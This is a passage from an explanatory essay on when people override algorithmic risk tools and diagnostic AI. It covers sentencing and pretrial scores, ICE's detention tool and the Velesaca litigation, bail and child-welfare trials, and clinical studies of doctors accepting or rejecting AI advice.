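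Some of the young people who avoid prison through this mercy will commit crimes that prison would have prevented. A legislature willing to accept that risk could remove the points for youth from the score. Young defendants would then get the same allowance in every courtroom, but the tool would lose one of its best predictors. It would also treat an impulsive 20-year-old and a calculating one alike, while a judge can treat them differently.

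Judges can use the same freedom for worse reasons, and Albright cites Stevenson and Doleac's study alongside the Kentucky results as evidence of racial gaps among defendants with the same score. Riley notes that overrides can also disadvantage older defendants, as one would expect if judges favour the young. The important difference is that a judge can cite youth in open court as a reason for a shorter sentence, and a higher court can decide whether it was a good reason, but no judge could defend a longer sentence by citing a defendant's race.

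### Pretrial and parole officers

Figures such as Virginia's 57% count only departures from a finished recommendation. Riley interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work and found that staff also influence the advice before a judge sees it. Most of the interviews were in Virginia, where pretrial officers use a different tool from the one used for sentencing. Officers can formally override the pretrial tool's recommendation by giving the court a written reason, but they also have to decide what counts as a risk factor. For example, the tool treats people as employed if they work at least 20 hours a week or are someone's main carer. One officer also counted work that people had not declared for tax, because he or she thought a job mattered for the structure it gave people's time.

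In one Virginia jurisdiction, pretrial officers suspected jail staff of falsely reporting that defendants had declined their interviews, to avoid arranging them. Without an interview there is no score, and a judge may take the missing score as a sign that the defendant refused to cooperate, and may be harsher as a result. A count of formal overrides would not include these cases, or those where generous scoring of employment makes the advice more lenient.

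Harsher overrides may sometimes prevent crime. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examined 8,352 people on parole in Georgia whose risk scores were next to a cut-off between supervision levels. Parole officers supervised 1,254 of them more strictly than the tool advised and 941 less strictly. Stricter supervision was associated with 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points less reoffending over three years, while more lenient supervision was associated with no significant difference. The researchers argue that the true benefit of strictness may be even larger, because officers chose people they thought more dangerous. This is doubtful, because although the people supervised more strictly had more past arrests for violence, they were also older and had fewer arrests for felonies, property crimes and drug offences, all of which could make them less likely to reoffend. The researchers say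 that Georgia assigned officers at random, but their main calculation still compares people whom officers chose to treat differently, perhaps for unrecorded reasons. The study therefore gives some reason to think that stricter overrides helped, but it doesn't show how much of the difference the officers caused.

### A tool meant to limit immigration detention

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests people the government wants to deport, and its officers make the first decision about whether to hold them while their cases continue. This detention is civil, so it is not supposed to be a punishment. For many of these people, the law lets ICE choose between detention, release on a bond of at least $1,500, and release on conditions. The regulations allow an officer to release someone who shows that they pose no danger and will probably attend their hearings.

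In 2009 an ICE study recommended a risk tool to help the agency reserve detention for people who posed serious risks. Koulish (2018), in *Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era*, describes how ICE adapted a tool from the criminal justice system, where similar tools had reduced pretrial detention. ICE was using this Risk Classification Assessment nationwide by January 2013. It rates a person's danger to the public and risk of flight. At first it could recommend release, release on bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor. Outsiders could not examine its method until Evans and Koulish obtained it and published it in *Manipulating Risk* (2020).

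According to Hausman, ICE officers overrode the tool's recommendations to release well over half the time, but almost never overrode its recommendations to detain. Hausman knows of no other setting where officials almost never rejected a risk tool's advice to detain. One possible reason is that ICE officers answer to supervisors, whereas judges are independent.

Koulish and Calvo (2021), in *The Human Factor*, measure this harshness by comparing how often officers disagreed with low and high scores. In simplified form:

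punitive gap = (share of low-risk scores rejected) − (share of high-risk scores rejected)

The gap would be zero if officers rejected both kinds of score equally often. A large positive gap means they mostly used their discretion to detain. Koulish and Calvo found that the political context affected how often officers disagreed with the tool, and that their disagreement informed harsher versions of its scoring rules. When officers kept rejecting lenient advice, ICE could either ask whether they were wrong or change the tool to match their decisions.

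### The 2017 change of settings

On June 5, 2017, ICE removed the tool's ability to recommend release. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, confirmed the change in a statement that appears in Quartz's *US border agents hacked their “risk assessment” system to recommend detention*, saying it was meant to bring the process into line with an executive order on immigration enforcement. An ICE spokesman told Vice, for *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*, that the tool could still make recommendations about bond or leave the decision to an officer. But Hausman's analysis indicates that only detention and referral to a supervisor remained, and court papers date the loss of the bond recommendation to about 2015.

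ICE removed the tool's option to recommend release, even for the safest people. A lower risk threshold would have made the advice stricter but still let those people qualify. ICE also cut the tool's referrals to supervisors by two-thirds. The tool then recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

This was an override by the institution, much like commanders changing the limits within which a targeting system operates.

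Hausman compared decisions just before and just after June 5. The kind of people ICE arrested was unlikely to change overnight, so a sudden drop in releases probably came from the software. Nationally, the share of people ICE released, with or without bond, fell from about 10% to about 5%. Officers rejected detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, although the tool now recommended detaining many more people. Hausman also found that supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who decided to release someone.

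The change also made override rates misleading. Before June 2017, an auditor would have seen officers rejecting most of the tool's recommendations to release. Afterwards the tool made no such recommendations, so officers appeared to agree with it almost all the time. Agreement rose because ICE had made the harsher override the tool's standard advice, though the rise would have looked like better compliance.

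Hausman could not separate the effect of removing the release option from the effect of changes ICE made to the flight-risk score at the same time. The drop in releases also does not show how many of the people ICE detained would have fled or harmed someone. The evidence that the new settings increased detention is much stronger than the evidence that each additional detention was a mistake.

An elected government may choose to accept less risk than the one before it, which is a reason to let the agency make such a change. But a government that wants stricter detention can announce a new rule, defend it and let courts examine it, and Hausman argues that policy changes made through software should be equally open. Officers who saw only "detain" on the screen could easily have mistaken a political decision for an assessment of the person in front of them.

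### The New York lawsuit

The effects were especially clear in New York. In February 2020, lawyers from the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) and The Bronx Defenders, a public defence organisation, sued on behalf of Jose Velesaca, an Ecuadorian man whom ICE had detained, and others in his position. The case, Velesaca v. Decker, alleged that ICE's New York office had adopted an unannounced policy of releasing almost nobody. Hausman, then a doctoral student, analysed ICE's records for the plaintiffs. The judge, Alvin Hellerstein, set out the results in *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2020):

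| ICE's New York office | January 2013 to June 5, 2017 | June 6, 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone: released | 2,227 of 13,532 (16%) | 109 of 6,788 (under 2%) |
| Everyone: bond set | 1,719 (13%) | 4 of 6,901 (under 0.1%) |
| Low risk: released | 348 of 874 (40%) | 9 of 322 (3%) |
| Low risk: bond set | 61 (7%) | 3 of 322 (1%) |
| Low risk: detained without bond | 465 of 874 (53%) | 310 of 322 (96%) |

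"Low risk" here means that the tool rated both the person's danger and their flight risk as low. Even before the change, the office detained more than half of these people without bond. If it had kept to its earlier rate, it would have offered release or bond to about 150 of the 322 low-risk people in the later period, instead of 12. This estimate assumes that the two groups were similar, but the later group may have been safer if the new scoring made a low flight-risk rating harder to get.

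The software change alone probably doesn't explain what happened in New York. Releases fell by about half nationwide, where the same tool was in use, but nearly stopped in New York. The two comparisons cover different lengths of time, but the difference is large enough to suggest that local managers had also become stricter.

ICE denied having a no-release policy. One of its New York managers, William Joyce, accepted that the office had refused release to most people, but said that officers had considered each case individually. According to Joyce, 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved someone with a criminal conviction or pending charges, and more people nationwide were missing their hearings after release. Government lawyers argued that people were getting individual consideration because a supervisor made each final decision after using the tool, which left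 decisions "squarely in the hands of ICE personnel".

Hellerstein was not persuaded, and in March 2020 he found a clear and substantial likelihood that the plaintiffs could prove the policy existed, relying heavily on the release figures. ICE had not argued that such a policy would be lawful. Immigration law allows officials to use reasonable presumptions, but it also requires some individual judgment, and an agency may not abandon its own regulations without explanation. The judge ordered the New York office to stop using any practice stricter than those in place before June 6, 2017.

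The ruling did not mean that ICE should have released everyone in the case. Velesaca had two convictions for drunk driving, and an immigration judge later refused him bond because of them. But the complaint alleged that immigration judges granted bond to about 40% of the people who eventually got a hearing, often after weeks or months in jail. If that figure is right, judges who looked at cases individually often disagreed with ICE's decision to detain.

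ICE's refusal to release people also created an extreme form of the selective labels problem. With only 109 releases in more than two years, a same-rate comparison of the New York office's decisions with the tool's would have had very little outcome data.

### The tool since 2020

ICE appealed the order but withdrew the appeal in October 2020, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*. Two months later the plaintiffs asked the judge to enforce the order. Their filing (NYCLU, 2020) cited testimony from ICE's witness that the agency had not identified or changed any substantive policy to comply. ICE was still using the tool with the changes it made in June 2017.

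The two sides settled in March 2022. In the *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (2022), the New York office continued to dispute the allegations. According to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, ICE had to consider release in every covered case, take disabilities and other vulnerabilities into account, and document each assessment. The settlement also required officer training.

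Little changed, and in 2025 Hellerstein ruled that the office was violating the settlement. According to the figures behind the ruling, reported by Newsday, ICE released people in 0.8% of cases and set bond in 0.4% between March 2022 and February 2025. Most of that period fell under President Biden, so near-total detention outlasted the administration that had removed the release option. The judge ordered ICE to work out a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers and extended the monitoring by a day for each day the agency failed to comply.

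The 2020 testimony is the latest court evidence of how ICE has configured the tool, and it is unclear whether the agency has since restored the release option. The option may matter less now. *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants* (Villagran, 2026) describes a "mandatory detention" policy that hundreds of federal judges had ruled against by September 2026, and the Supreme Court may soon rule on it. If the policy survives, officers will have no release decision to make for the people it covers, whatever the tool recommends.

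## Overrides that improved decisions in Dane County and Allegheny County

In Kentucky and in immigration detention, officials mostly overrode a tool to be harsher than it advised. In Dane County, Wisconsin, most overrides were more lenient than the tool's advice. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare hotline staff were less likely to follow risk scores when the scores were wrong. The two counties provide some of the best evidence that people can protect others by overriding a tool.

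### The Dane County trial

In 2017 Dane County, which includes Madison, began using the Public Safety Assessment at defendants' first court hearings. Like the mid-Atlantic city's tool, the assessment scores the risks of missing court and of a new arrest from 1 to 6, but it also has a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A local formula turns these into a recommendation for either a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court, or cash bail, which the defendant must pay to get out of jail.

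From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab and the county ran a randomised trial. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that a clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. The judge received a printout with the scores and the recommendation only if the number was even. Prosecutors could not see the next number, so they could not steer a case into either group.

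The judge always had private information as well. A police officer's sworn statement described the events behind the arrest. Defence lawyers sometimes explained how long the person had lived in the area and whether they had a job or family there, and prosecutors sometimes added details about the arrest or the person's record.

The main comparison comes from Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, and covers 1,891 people's first arrests in the study. An earlier version, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), gives the number of cases in which the judge and the tool agreed:

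| Tool's advice and judge's decision | Judge did not see the advice | Judge saw the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 (54%) | 543 (57%) |
| Tool advised cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 195 (21%) | 162 (17%) |
| Tool advised a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 89 (9%) | 70 (7%) |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 (16%) | 173 (18%) |

Seeing the advice made the judge agree with it somewhat more often. Even so, the judge overrode it in 232 of 948 cases, and 70% of those overrides were lenient.

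### Comparing the judge, the tool, and the judge with the tool

Ben-Michael and colleagues ask what each person would have done if released on a signature bond. A judge can make two kinds of mistake. One is to give a signature bond to someone who then gets arrested again, and the other is to require cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble. If p₁₀ is the share of cases with the first mistake and p₀₁ the share with the second, the total cost of errors is

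R = p₁₀ + c × p₀₁

where c is how bad an unnecessary cash bail is compared with a mistaken signature bond. If c is 1, the two are equally bad.

Nobody can observe p₀₁ directly because of the selective labels problem. Randomisation still makes it possible to compare the judge's decisions with and without the printout, because both groups should contain the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble. Suppose that out of every 100 defendants, the judge gives signature bonds to 57 such people without the printout and to 60 with it. The printout then prevents three unnecessary cash bails per 100 defendants, even though the total number remains unknown.

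Evaluating the tool alone is harder, since it never decided a case by itself. Its results can differ from the judge's only in cases where its recommendation differed from the judge's decision. In 195 of these cases, the tool recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, so the court records show what happened under the signature bond. In the other 89, the tool recommended a signature bond and the judge chose cash bail. The records can't show what would have happened under a signature bond in those cases, so the researchers calculate the best and worst possible results for the tool.

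For example, suppose that 65 of the 195 people were arrested again. The tool would have required unnecessary cash bail from the other 130. It would have spared at most the 89 people who had to post cash bail only under the judge's decisions, so it would have imposed at least 41 more unnecessary bails than the judge. It might also have made up to 65 fewer mistaken releases. Even in this worst case for the judge, the judge's decisions would be better if an unnecessary bail were more than about 1.6 times as bad as a mistaken release. The actual analysis uses the recorded outcomes, narrows the range with data from both groups and allows for chance.

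### The tool's excess harshness

Showing the judge the advice did not significantly change the rate of unnecessary cash bail or of mistaken releases. Using the tool alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed, without clearly reducing mistaken releases. The pattern was similar whether or not the judge had seen the advice.

Whether the judge was better overall depends on how bad each kind of error is. For new arrests, the evidence clearly shows that the judge did better only if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a mistaken signature bond. The 2024 version puts this threshold at 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for new violent arrests. The evidence doesn't clearly show that the tool did better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. But if the two mistakes are equally bad, the result for new arrests is ambiguous, so the paper's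 conclusion that the tool was "less accurate" goes further than its evidence on total errors. The evidence that the tool recommended cash bail too often is much stronger.

The tool's excess harshness was clearest for non-white defendants, although it does not use race. The tool would have made more errors in total than the judge for these defendants, even with both kinds of mistake counted equally. The results for white defendants were less certain, so the tool may have been too harsh on them as well. Keeping the final decision with the judge therefore seems to have protected non-white defendants from some unnecessary bail. Showing the judge the tool's advice had no clear effect on racial differences.

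The researchers also gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, an early open-weight language model, and asked it to decide the same cases. It too would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge. Current models are much more capable, so this result is weak evidence of how they would do, especially if they could read the police statement and hear the lawyers.

The judge was not necessarily good at choosing which advice to reject. Ben-Michael and colleagues grouped cases by the tool's advice and again found no significant improvement when the judge could see it. They also looked for the best rule for when the judge should follow the advice. The rule they found was to follow it only when both risk scores were fairly high and the tool had flagged a risk of violence, but even this would barely have reduced errors.

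### How far the Dane County result reaches

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) reports that only one judge took part. The county's summary of the final results refers to "Commissioners", the officials who hold these hearings, so more than one may have taken part over the whole trial. The comparison may still describe one unusually capable person, like the one in ten judges who beat the tool in the mid-Atlantic city.

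Unlike the mid-Atlantic study's same-rate comparison, the Dane County study also counted differences in overall harshness. A judge who ranks defendants no better than the tool could still impose less unnecessary bail by requiring bail less often.

A county could achieve some of the same improvement by changing the formula that turns the tool's risk scores into recommendations. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) explains that each community can choose its own formula, although the risk scores work the same way everywhere. Some of the harshness that the judge corrected may therefore have come from Dane County's formula rather than the risk scores.

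Another difficulty is that the judge saw the advice in only half the cases. Raji and Liu argue that a judge who wants to be consistent might ignore advice that is often missing, or might learn patterns from it and apply them to cases without a printout. Either habit would make the two groups look more alike than they would if one judge always had the tool and another never did. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by using only each person's first arrest. In January 2020, as Clark-Bernhardt (2019) had announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, the county began printing the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody. If regular exposure makes judges follow the advice more, the trial underestimates how much the advice has affected decisions since then.

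The three-way comparison also uses only interim data, from about 40% of the trial's cases and with a year of follow-up. Its authors present it as an illustration of their method. The final results, with two years of follow-up, appear in a summary by Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Judges who saw the advice moved modestly towards it. For example, among people scoring 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, 45% got a signature bond when the judge had the printout and 58% without it. But the printout had no significant effect on new arrests, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. This fits Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

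Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lack of effect. The tool was poor at distinguishing higher-risk people in Dane County, and bail seems to have changed the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. The three-way comparison treats cash bail as correct whenever the person would have offended on a signature bond, even if bail would not have prevented the offence. In such cases cash bail may have done no good, and the tool's extra harshness would have improved safety even less than the error rates imply.

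### Wrong scores at the Allegheny County hotline

Workers at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. If they dismiss a report, a child may remain in danger, but an investigation can be traumatic for a family that has done nothing wrong. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which searches official records on everyone in a case, including welfare, criminal justice and health data. It predicts whether each child will be placed outside the home and whether someone will report the family again. Each prediction gets a score from 1 to 20, and the worker sees only the highest score among all the children in the case.

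If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, but a worker can still dismiss the report with a supervisor's approval.

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a fault had been corrupting the scores. Some database searches wrongly returned zeros, as if a person had no relevant history. The county disclosed the fault, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova used it as a natural experiment in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). They recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with the scores they saw. Their main analysis covered 11,802 reports in which workers could choose whether to investigate.

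Workers investigated 66% of all cases that the screen labelled mandatory and 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake, so they overrode wrong labels more often than labels in general. They still investigated most of the wrongly labelled families, but many errors were small, and a family just below the cut-off might well have needed a visit anyway.

Workers were better at noticing when the displayed score was too low than when it was too high. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. When the true score should have triggered the mandatory label, workers investigated at about the same rate whatever the screen showed, even if the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. They noticed scores that were too high mainly at the top of the scale.

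The investigations suggest that the workers had noticed real problems. Among investigated families in the same 11-to-15 range, the agency offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. Nobody knows what investigators would have found if they had looked into the reports that workers dismissed.

This is good evidence that people can catch a faulty calculation, but weaker evidence that they can improve on a tool that works properly, because the study's "right" answer is the tool's own corrected score. The corrected scores may also include information that the agency learned later, such as a change in who it believed had harmed the child, which could make some workers look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this mattered much less than the false zeros.

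### The gap between Black and white children

A 2022 study by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. The county then supplied better data, including corrected identification numbers for children, and the team repeated the whole analysis. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, report these revised investigation rates:

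| Who decided | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The simulated policy would lead to more investigations overall because it investigates every child whom the tool rates as high risk, but that increase doesn't explain the larger gap. Investigating only the mandatory cases would have covered 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, making Black children more than 1.5 times as likely to be investigated. When workers decided, Black children were less than 1.2 times as likely as white children to be investigated.

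The workers kept the tool from widening the racial gap, but the gap was almost the same as before the county adopted the tool. The phrase "reduce racial disparities" in the study's title is therefore true only in comparison with letting the tool decide alone. The simulation also assumes that the county would have investigated every case the tool rated high-risk, which the county had never proposed.

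A smaller gap is not necessarily better for children, since some may have needed the investigations that workers declined to open. The study cannot settle this. The tool alone was more accurate than the workers in the original analysis (51.0% to 46.5%), but the workers were slightly ahead with the better data (50.4% to 48.4%). Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which was more accurate overall. They also note that these figures measure accuracy at predicting the outcomes the tool was designed to predict, while workers may be trying to judge something else, such as whether a child is in danger now. The finding about race is more robust, since it barely changed between the two analyses.

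A score can also correct workers' racial bias. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, giving workers access to an algorithm's score reduced unwarranted racial differences in investigations of low-risk children. This may be because a low score led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

### Why these overrides may have helped

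Overrides seem to have helped in different ways in the two counties. In Dane County, the tool tended to recommend cash bail, so a more lenient judge could correct many of its errors without recognising each one. In Allegheny County, the fault made some scores too high and others too low, so workers could correct them only by noticing something about the particular case. Immigration officers also leaned consistently in one direction, but they were overriding recommendations to release people the tool rated as low risk.

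Good information probably improved these overrides. Allegheny workers heard the call and could open the same official records that the tool had misread. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe this access was important, as were having time to use it and having learned the job before the tool existed. They could not test any of these explanations, and workers trained with the score from the start might trust it more. In Dane County, it is unclear how much the police statement and the lawyers' remarks helped the judge. A sister trial in four Utah counties may make this easier to study. According to *Triage Score* (2026), judges there decided from paper files alone, so the researchers could see everything the judges saw.

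Supervision is a less convincing explanation for why these overrides improved decisions. The Dane County judge could freely reject the tool's advice. Allegheny workers needed approval to dismiss a case labelled mandatory, but not to investigate a family with a low score, so the check discouraged only lenient overrides. Immigration officers also had supervisors, who became more likely to block releases after the 2017 software change. Requiring approval can make people justify an override, but it can also push their decisions towards what the institution prefers.

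## Physicians who override or accept diagnostic AI

Doctors who use diagnostic AI face much the same choice as judges and hotline workers, but their mistakes are easier to check. Researchers can test doctors on old cases with known diagnoses, which mostly removes the selective labels problem. A 2023 test of this kind started the current dispute over whether doctors make medical AI worse.

### The GPT-4 trial and its sequel

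In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their normal references, such as Google and medical databases, and a random half could also consult GPT-4, one of the leading models of the time, through an ordinary chat window. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the group with GPT-4 scored 2 points higher (95% confidence interval: 4 points lower to 8 points higher), so GPT-4 may have helped a little or not at all.

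The researchers also had GPT-4 answer the cases alone, three times each. Its median score was 92%, and they estimated its advantage over the doctors without GPT-4 at 16 points, with a wide interval of 2 to 30. They warned against concluding that the model should diagnose patients unsupervised. Clinicians had chosen and summarised the cases, so neither the doctors nor GPT-4 had to interview a patient or decide which facts to record.

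The doctors never saw the answers that scored 92%, so the gap between 76% and 92% does not show that they rejected good advice. A researcher had obtained those answers with a carefully developed prompt, while the doctors had to decide for themselves what to ask, and nine of the 25 in the GPT-4 group had used such a model at most once before. A doctor who asks a narrow question and gets a narrow answer has not overridden the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the trial did not measure why the doctors gained so little. They may have asked badly, stuck to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions.

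If doctors fail to ask for the AI's opinion, a hospital can train them or display it automatically. But if they see good advice and reject it, displaying more of it may achieve little.

Several of the same researchers then tested a version of GPT-4 that did not depend on the doctor asking good questions (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 2026). Seventy clinicians worked on the same six cases. They pasted each case into the system, which produced its own diagnoses, compared them with the clinician's and criticised both. One group saw the AI's opinion first. The other group answered first, then saw the AI's opinion and could revise their answers.

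| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinicians who answered before seeing the AI's opinion | 82% |
| Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which appears to be a rounded median. Neither group's score differed significantly from the AI's, but the comparison used only 30 AI answers, so it could easily have missed a gap of several points.

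Clinicians alone scored almost the same in both trials, as did the AI alone. The main difference was how the doctors received the AI's advice, which suggests that much of the original gap arose because doctors didn't get the model's full answer. The second group of doctors was also more used to AI, which may explain part of the improvement.

Giving the AI the clinician's answer first unexpectedly changed its diagnoses, even though it had instructions to ignore that answer and diagnose independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, compared with 3% when the AI did. A doctor who asks for a second opinion this way may partly be getting their own opinion back, which leaves less to disagree with.

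Graders in both trials used a 19-point scale on which the final diagnosis was worth only two points. Twelve points were for listing findings that supported or opposed three possible diagnoses, a task that suits software that writes quickly and thoroughly. A score of 92% therefore does not mean that GPT-4 diagnosed 92% of the patients correctly. But the AI helped with more than the lists. Among clinicians who answered before seeing the AI's opinion, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12.

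GPT-4 may also help doctors decide on treatment. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a randomised trial in which 92 doctors planned the care of patients in five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and took about two minutes longer per case.

### How doctors weigh advice they can see

Radiology is a cleaner test of whether doctors ignore good advice, because the software's prediction can appear beside the image without the doctor requesting it. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. In a talk summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Rajpurkar said that the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists on one standard measure and 90% on another. Yet seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. The researchers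 attributed this to "automation neglect", meaning that the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight.

A simplified version of Bayes' rule shows how this works. Suppose that a radiologist starts with some odds that a patient has a disease, and that the AI's result is L times as likely if the patient has it as if not:

final odds = starting odds × L^w

The weight w is 1 if the radiologist fully counts the AI's evidence, and 0 if the radiologist ignores it. Suppose the radiologist starts with a 20% probability of disease, or odds of 1 to 4, and L is 8. At full weight the odds become 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. At half weight the probability is only 41%. A radiologist who reports the disease when it seems more likely than not would override the AI at half weight, without deciding that the AI was wrong.

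It is reasonable for radiologists to discount the software's assessment somewhat, because it is based on the same image as their own and they shouldn't count the overlapping evidence twice. In the experiment, the radiologists seem to have discounted it too much.

The average also combined gains in some cases with losses in others. The AI's predictions helped most when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident, and did harm when the AI was uncertain. Rajpurkar therefore proposes letting the AI read the cases it is confident about and giving the rest to clinicians, who would see its prediction only if they were unsure. This would prevent many bad overrides, but nobody would check for cases in which the AI was confident but wrong.

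Radiologists may behave differently once they use a tool every day. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examines a system for detecting blood clots in the lungs during ordinary hospital work. Disagreement between radiologists and the system fell sharply at first and then levelled off. The disagreement rate cannot show whether the radiologists had learned to recognize when the system was right or had stopped checking it.

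In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made a diagnosis from ear images, saw the AI's recommendation and then gave a final diagnosis. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 assessments. They accepted the AI's recommendation in 395 of these and were right in 95.9% of them. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in only 31.7%, although the AI may also have been wrong in some of the cases they got wrong.

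More experienced physicians were right more often when they overrode the AI. When professors disagreed with the AI, they rejected its advice about a third of the time and were right in 11 of those 26 cases. Junior residents rejected it about a fifth of the time and were right in only eight of 48. The professors' overrides were still wrong more often than right, but banning all overrides would have prevented some correct ones.

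### When a doctor can improve on an accurate tool

Whether overrides help depends partly on how good the tool already is. Let a be the share of cases the AI gets right. Let s be the share of its correct answers that the doctor spoils, and f the share of its wrong answers that the doctor fixes. Together they get this share of cases right:

J = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)f

The doctor improves on the AI only if J is greater than a, which means

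f / s > a / (1 − a)

If a diagnostic AI is right 60% of the time, a doctor's overrides improve overall accuracy only if the doctor corrects wrong answers at more than 1.5 times the rate at which they change right answers to wrong ones. That ratio must exceed 9 if the AI is 90% accurate, and 99 if it is 99% accurate. Doctors can therefore become less useful as checkers as the AI improves, even if their own judgment stays the same.

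In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people, over a third of them final-year medical students, to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. In the first round the AI was right 90% of the time and the participants using it 81%. They must therefore have rejected more of the AI's correct answers than its wrong ones. The share of correct answers they rejected was between about 10%, if they corrected none of the AI's errors, and 21%, if they corrected all of them.

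*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It uses "augmentation" to mean that people with AI do better than people alone, and "synergy" to mean that they do better than both people alone and AI alone. On average, the combinations did worse than whichever was better by itself. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) says that at least 20 of the experiments were in medicine. It also reports that combinations did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI to begin with, but that adding a person reduced performance when the AI was more accurate.

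This evidence is broad but getting old, since most of the experiments predate the common use of large language models. People in short experiments also may not have time to learn when a tool fails. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the studies behind the review and argues that most gave participants little chance to learn. A radiologist who has used a system for two years might know its weak points. But doctors do not always discover these on the job, because they may never hear what happened to the patient.

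In *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 studies, all of clinical work. AI could improve clinicians' performance, but clinicians with AI rarely did better than both clinicians alone and AI alone. Clinicians benefited more when they saw the case and the AI's output at the same time, which counts against the common advice that doctors should reach their own view before seeing the AI's. Everett and colleagues also found no overall benefit from that order, and clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

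Combining human and machine judgments can still work if no single person has a veto. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research in which groups of several people and several AIs gave the most accurate diagnoses, because people and AIs tended to make different mistakes. This result also comes from written cases. It suggests that human judgment can add information even where a single doctor's overrides do harm, but a clinic would need several opinions on each patient to use this approach.

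### Accepting wrong advice

Doctors can also follow a tool when they should overrule it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al.) reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

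Doctors given the unaltered advice scored 84.9%, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice. These averages include three cases without planted errors, so the effect on the three cases with errors was probably larger.

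The doctors could choose whether to look at the AI's advice, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Those who didn't were not exposed to the planted errors, but they would also have missed any good advice.

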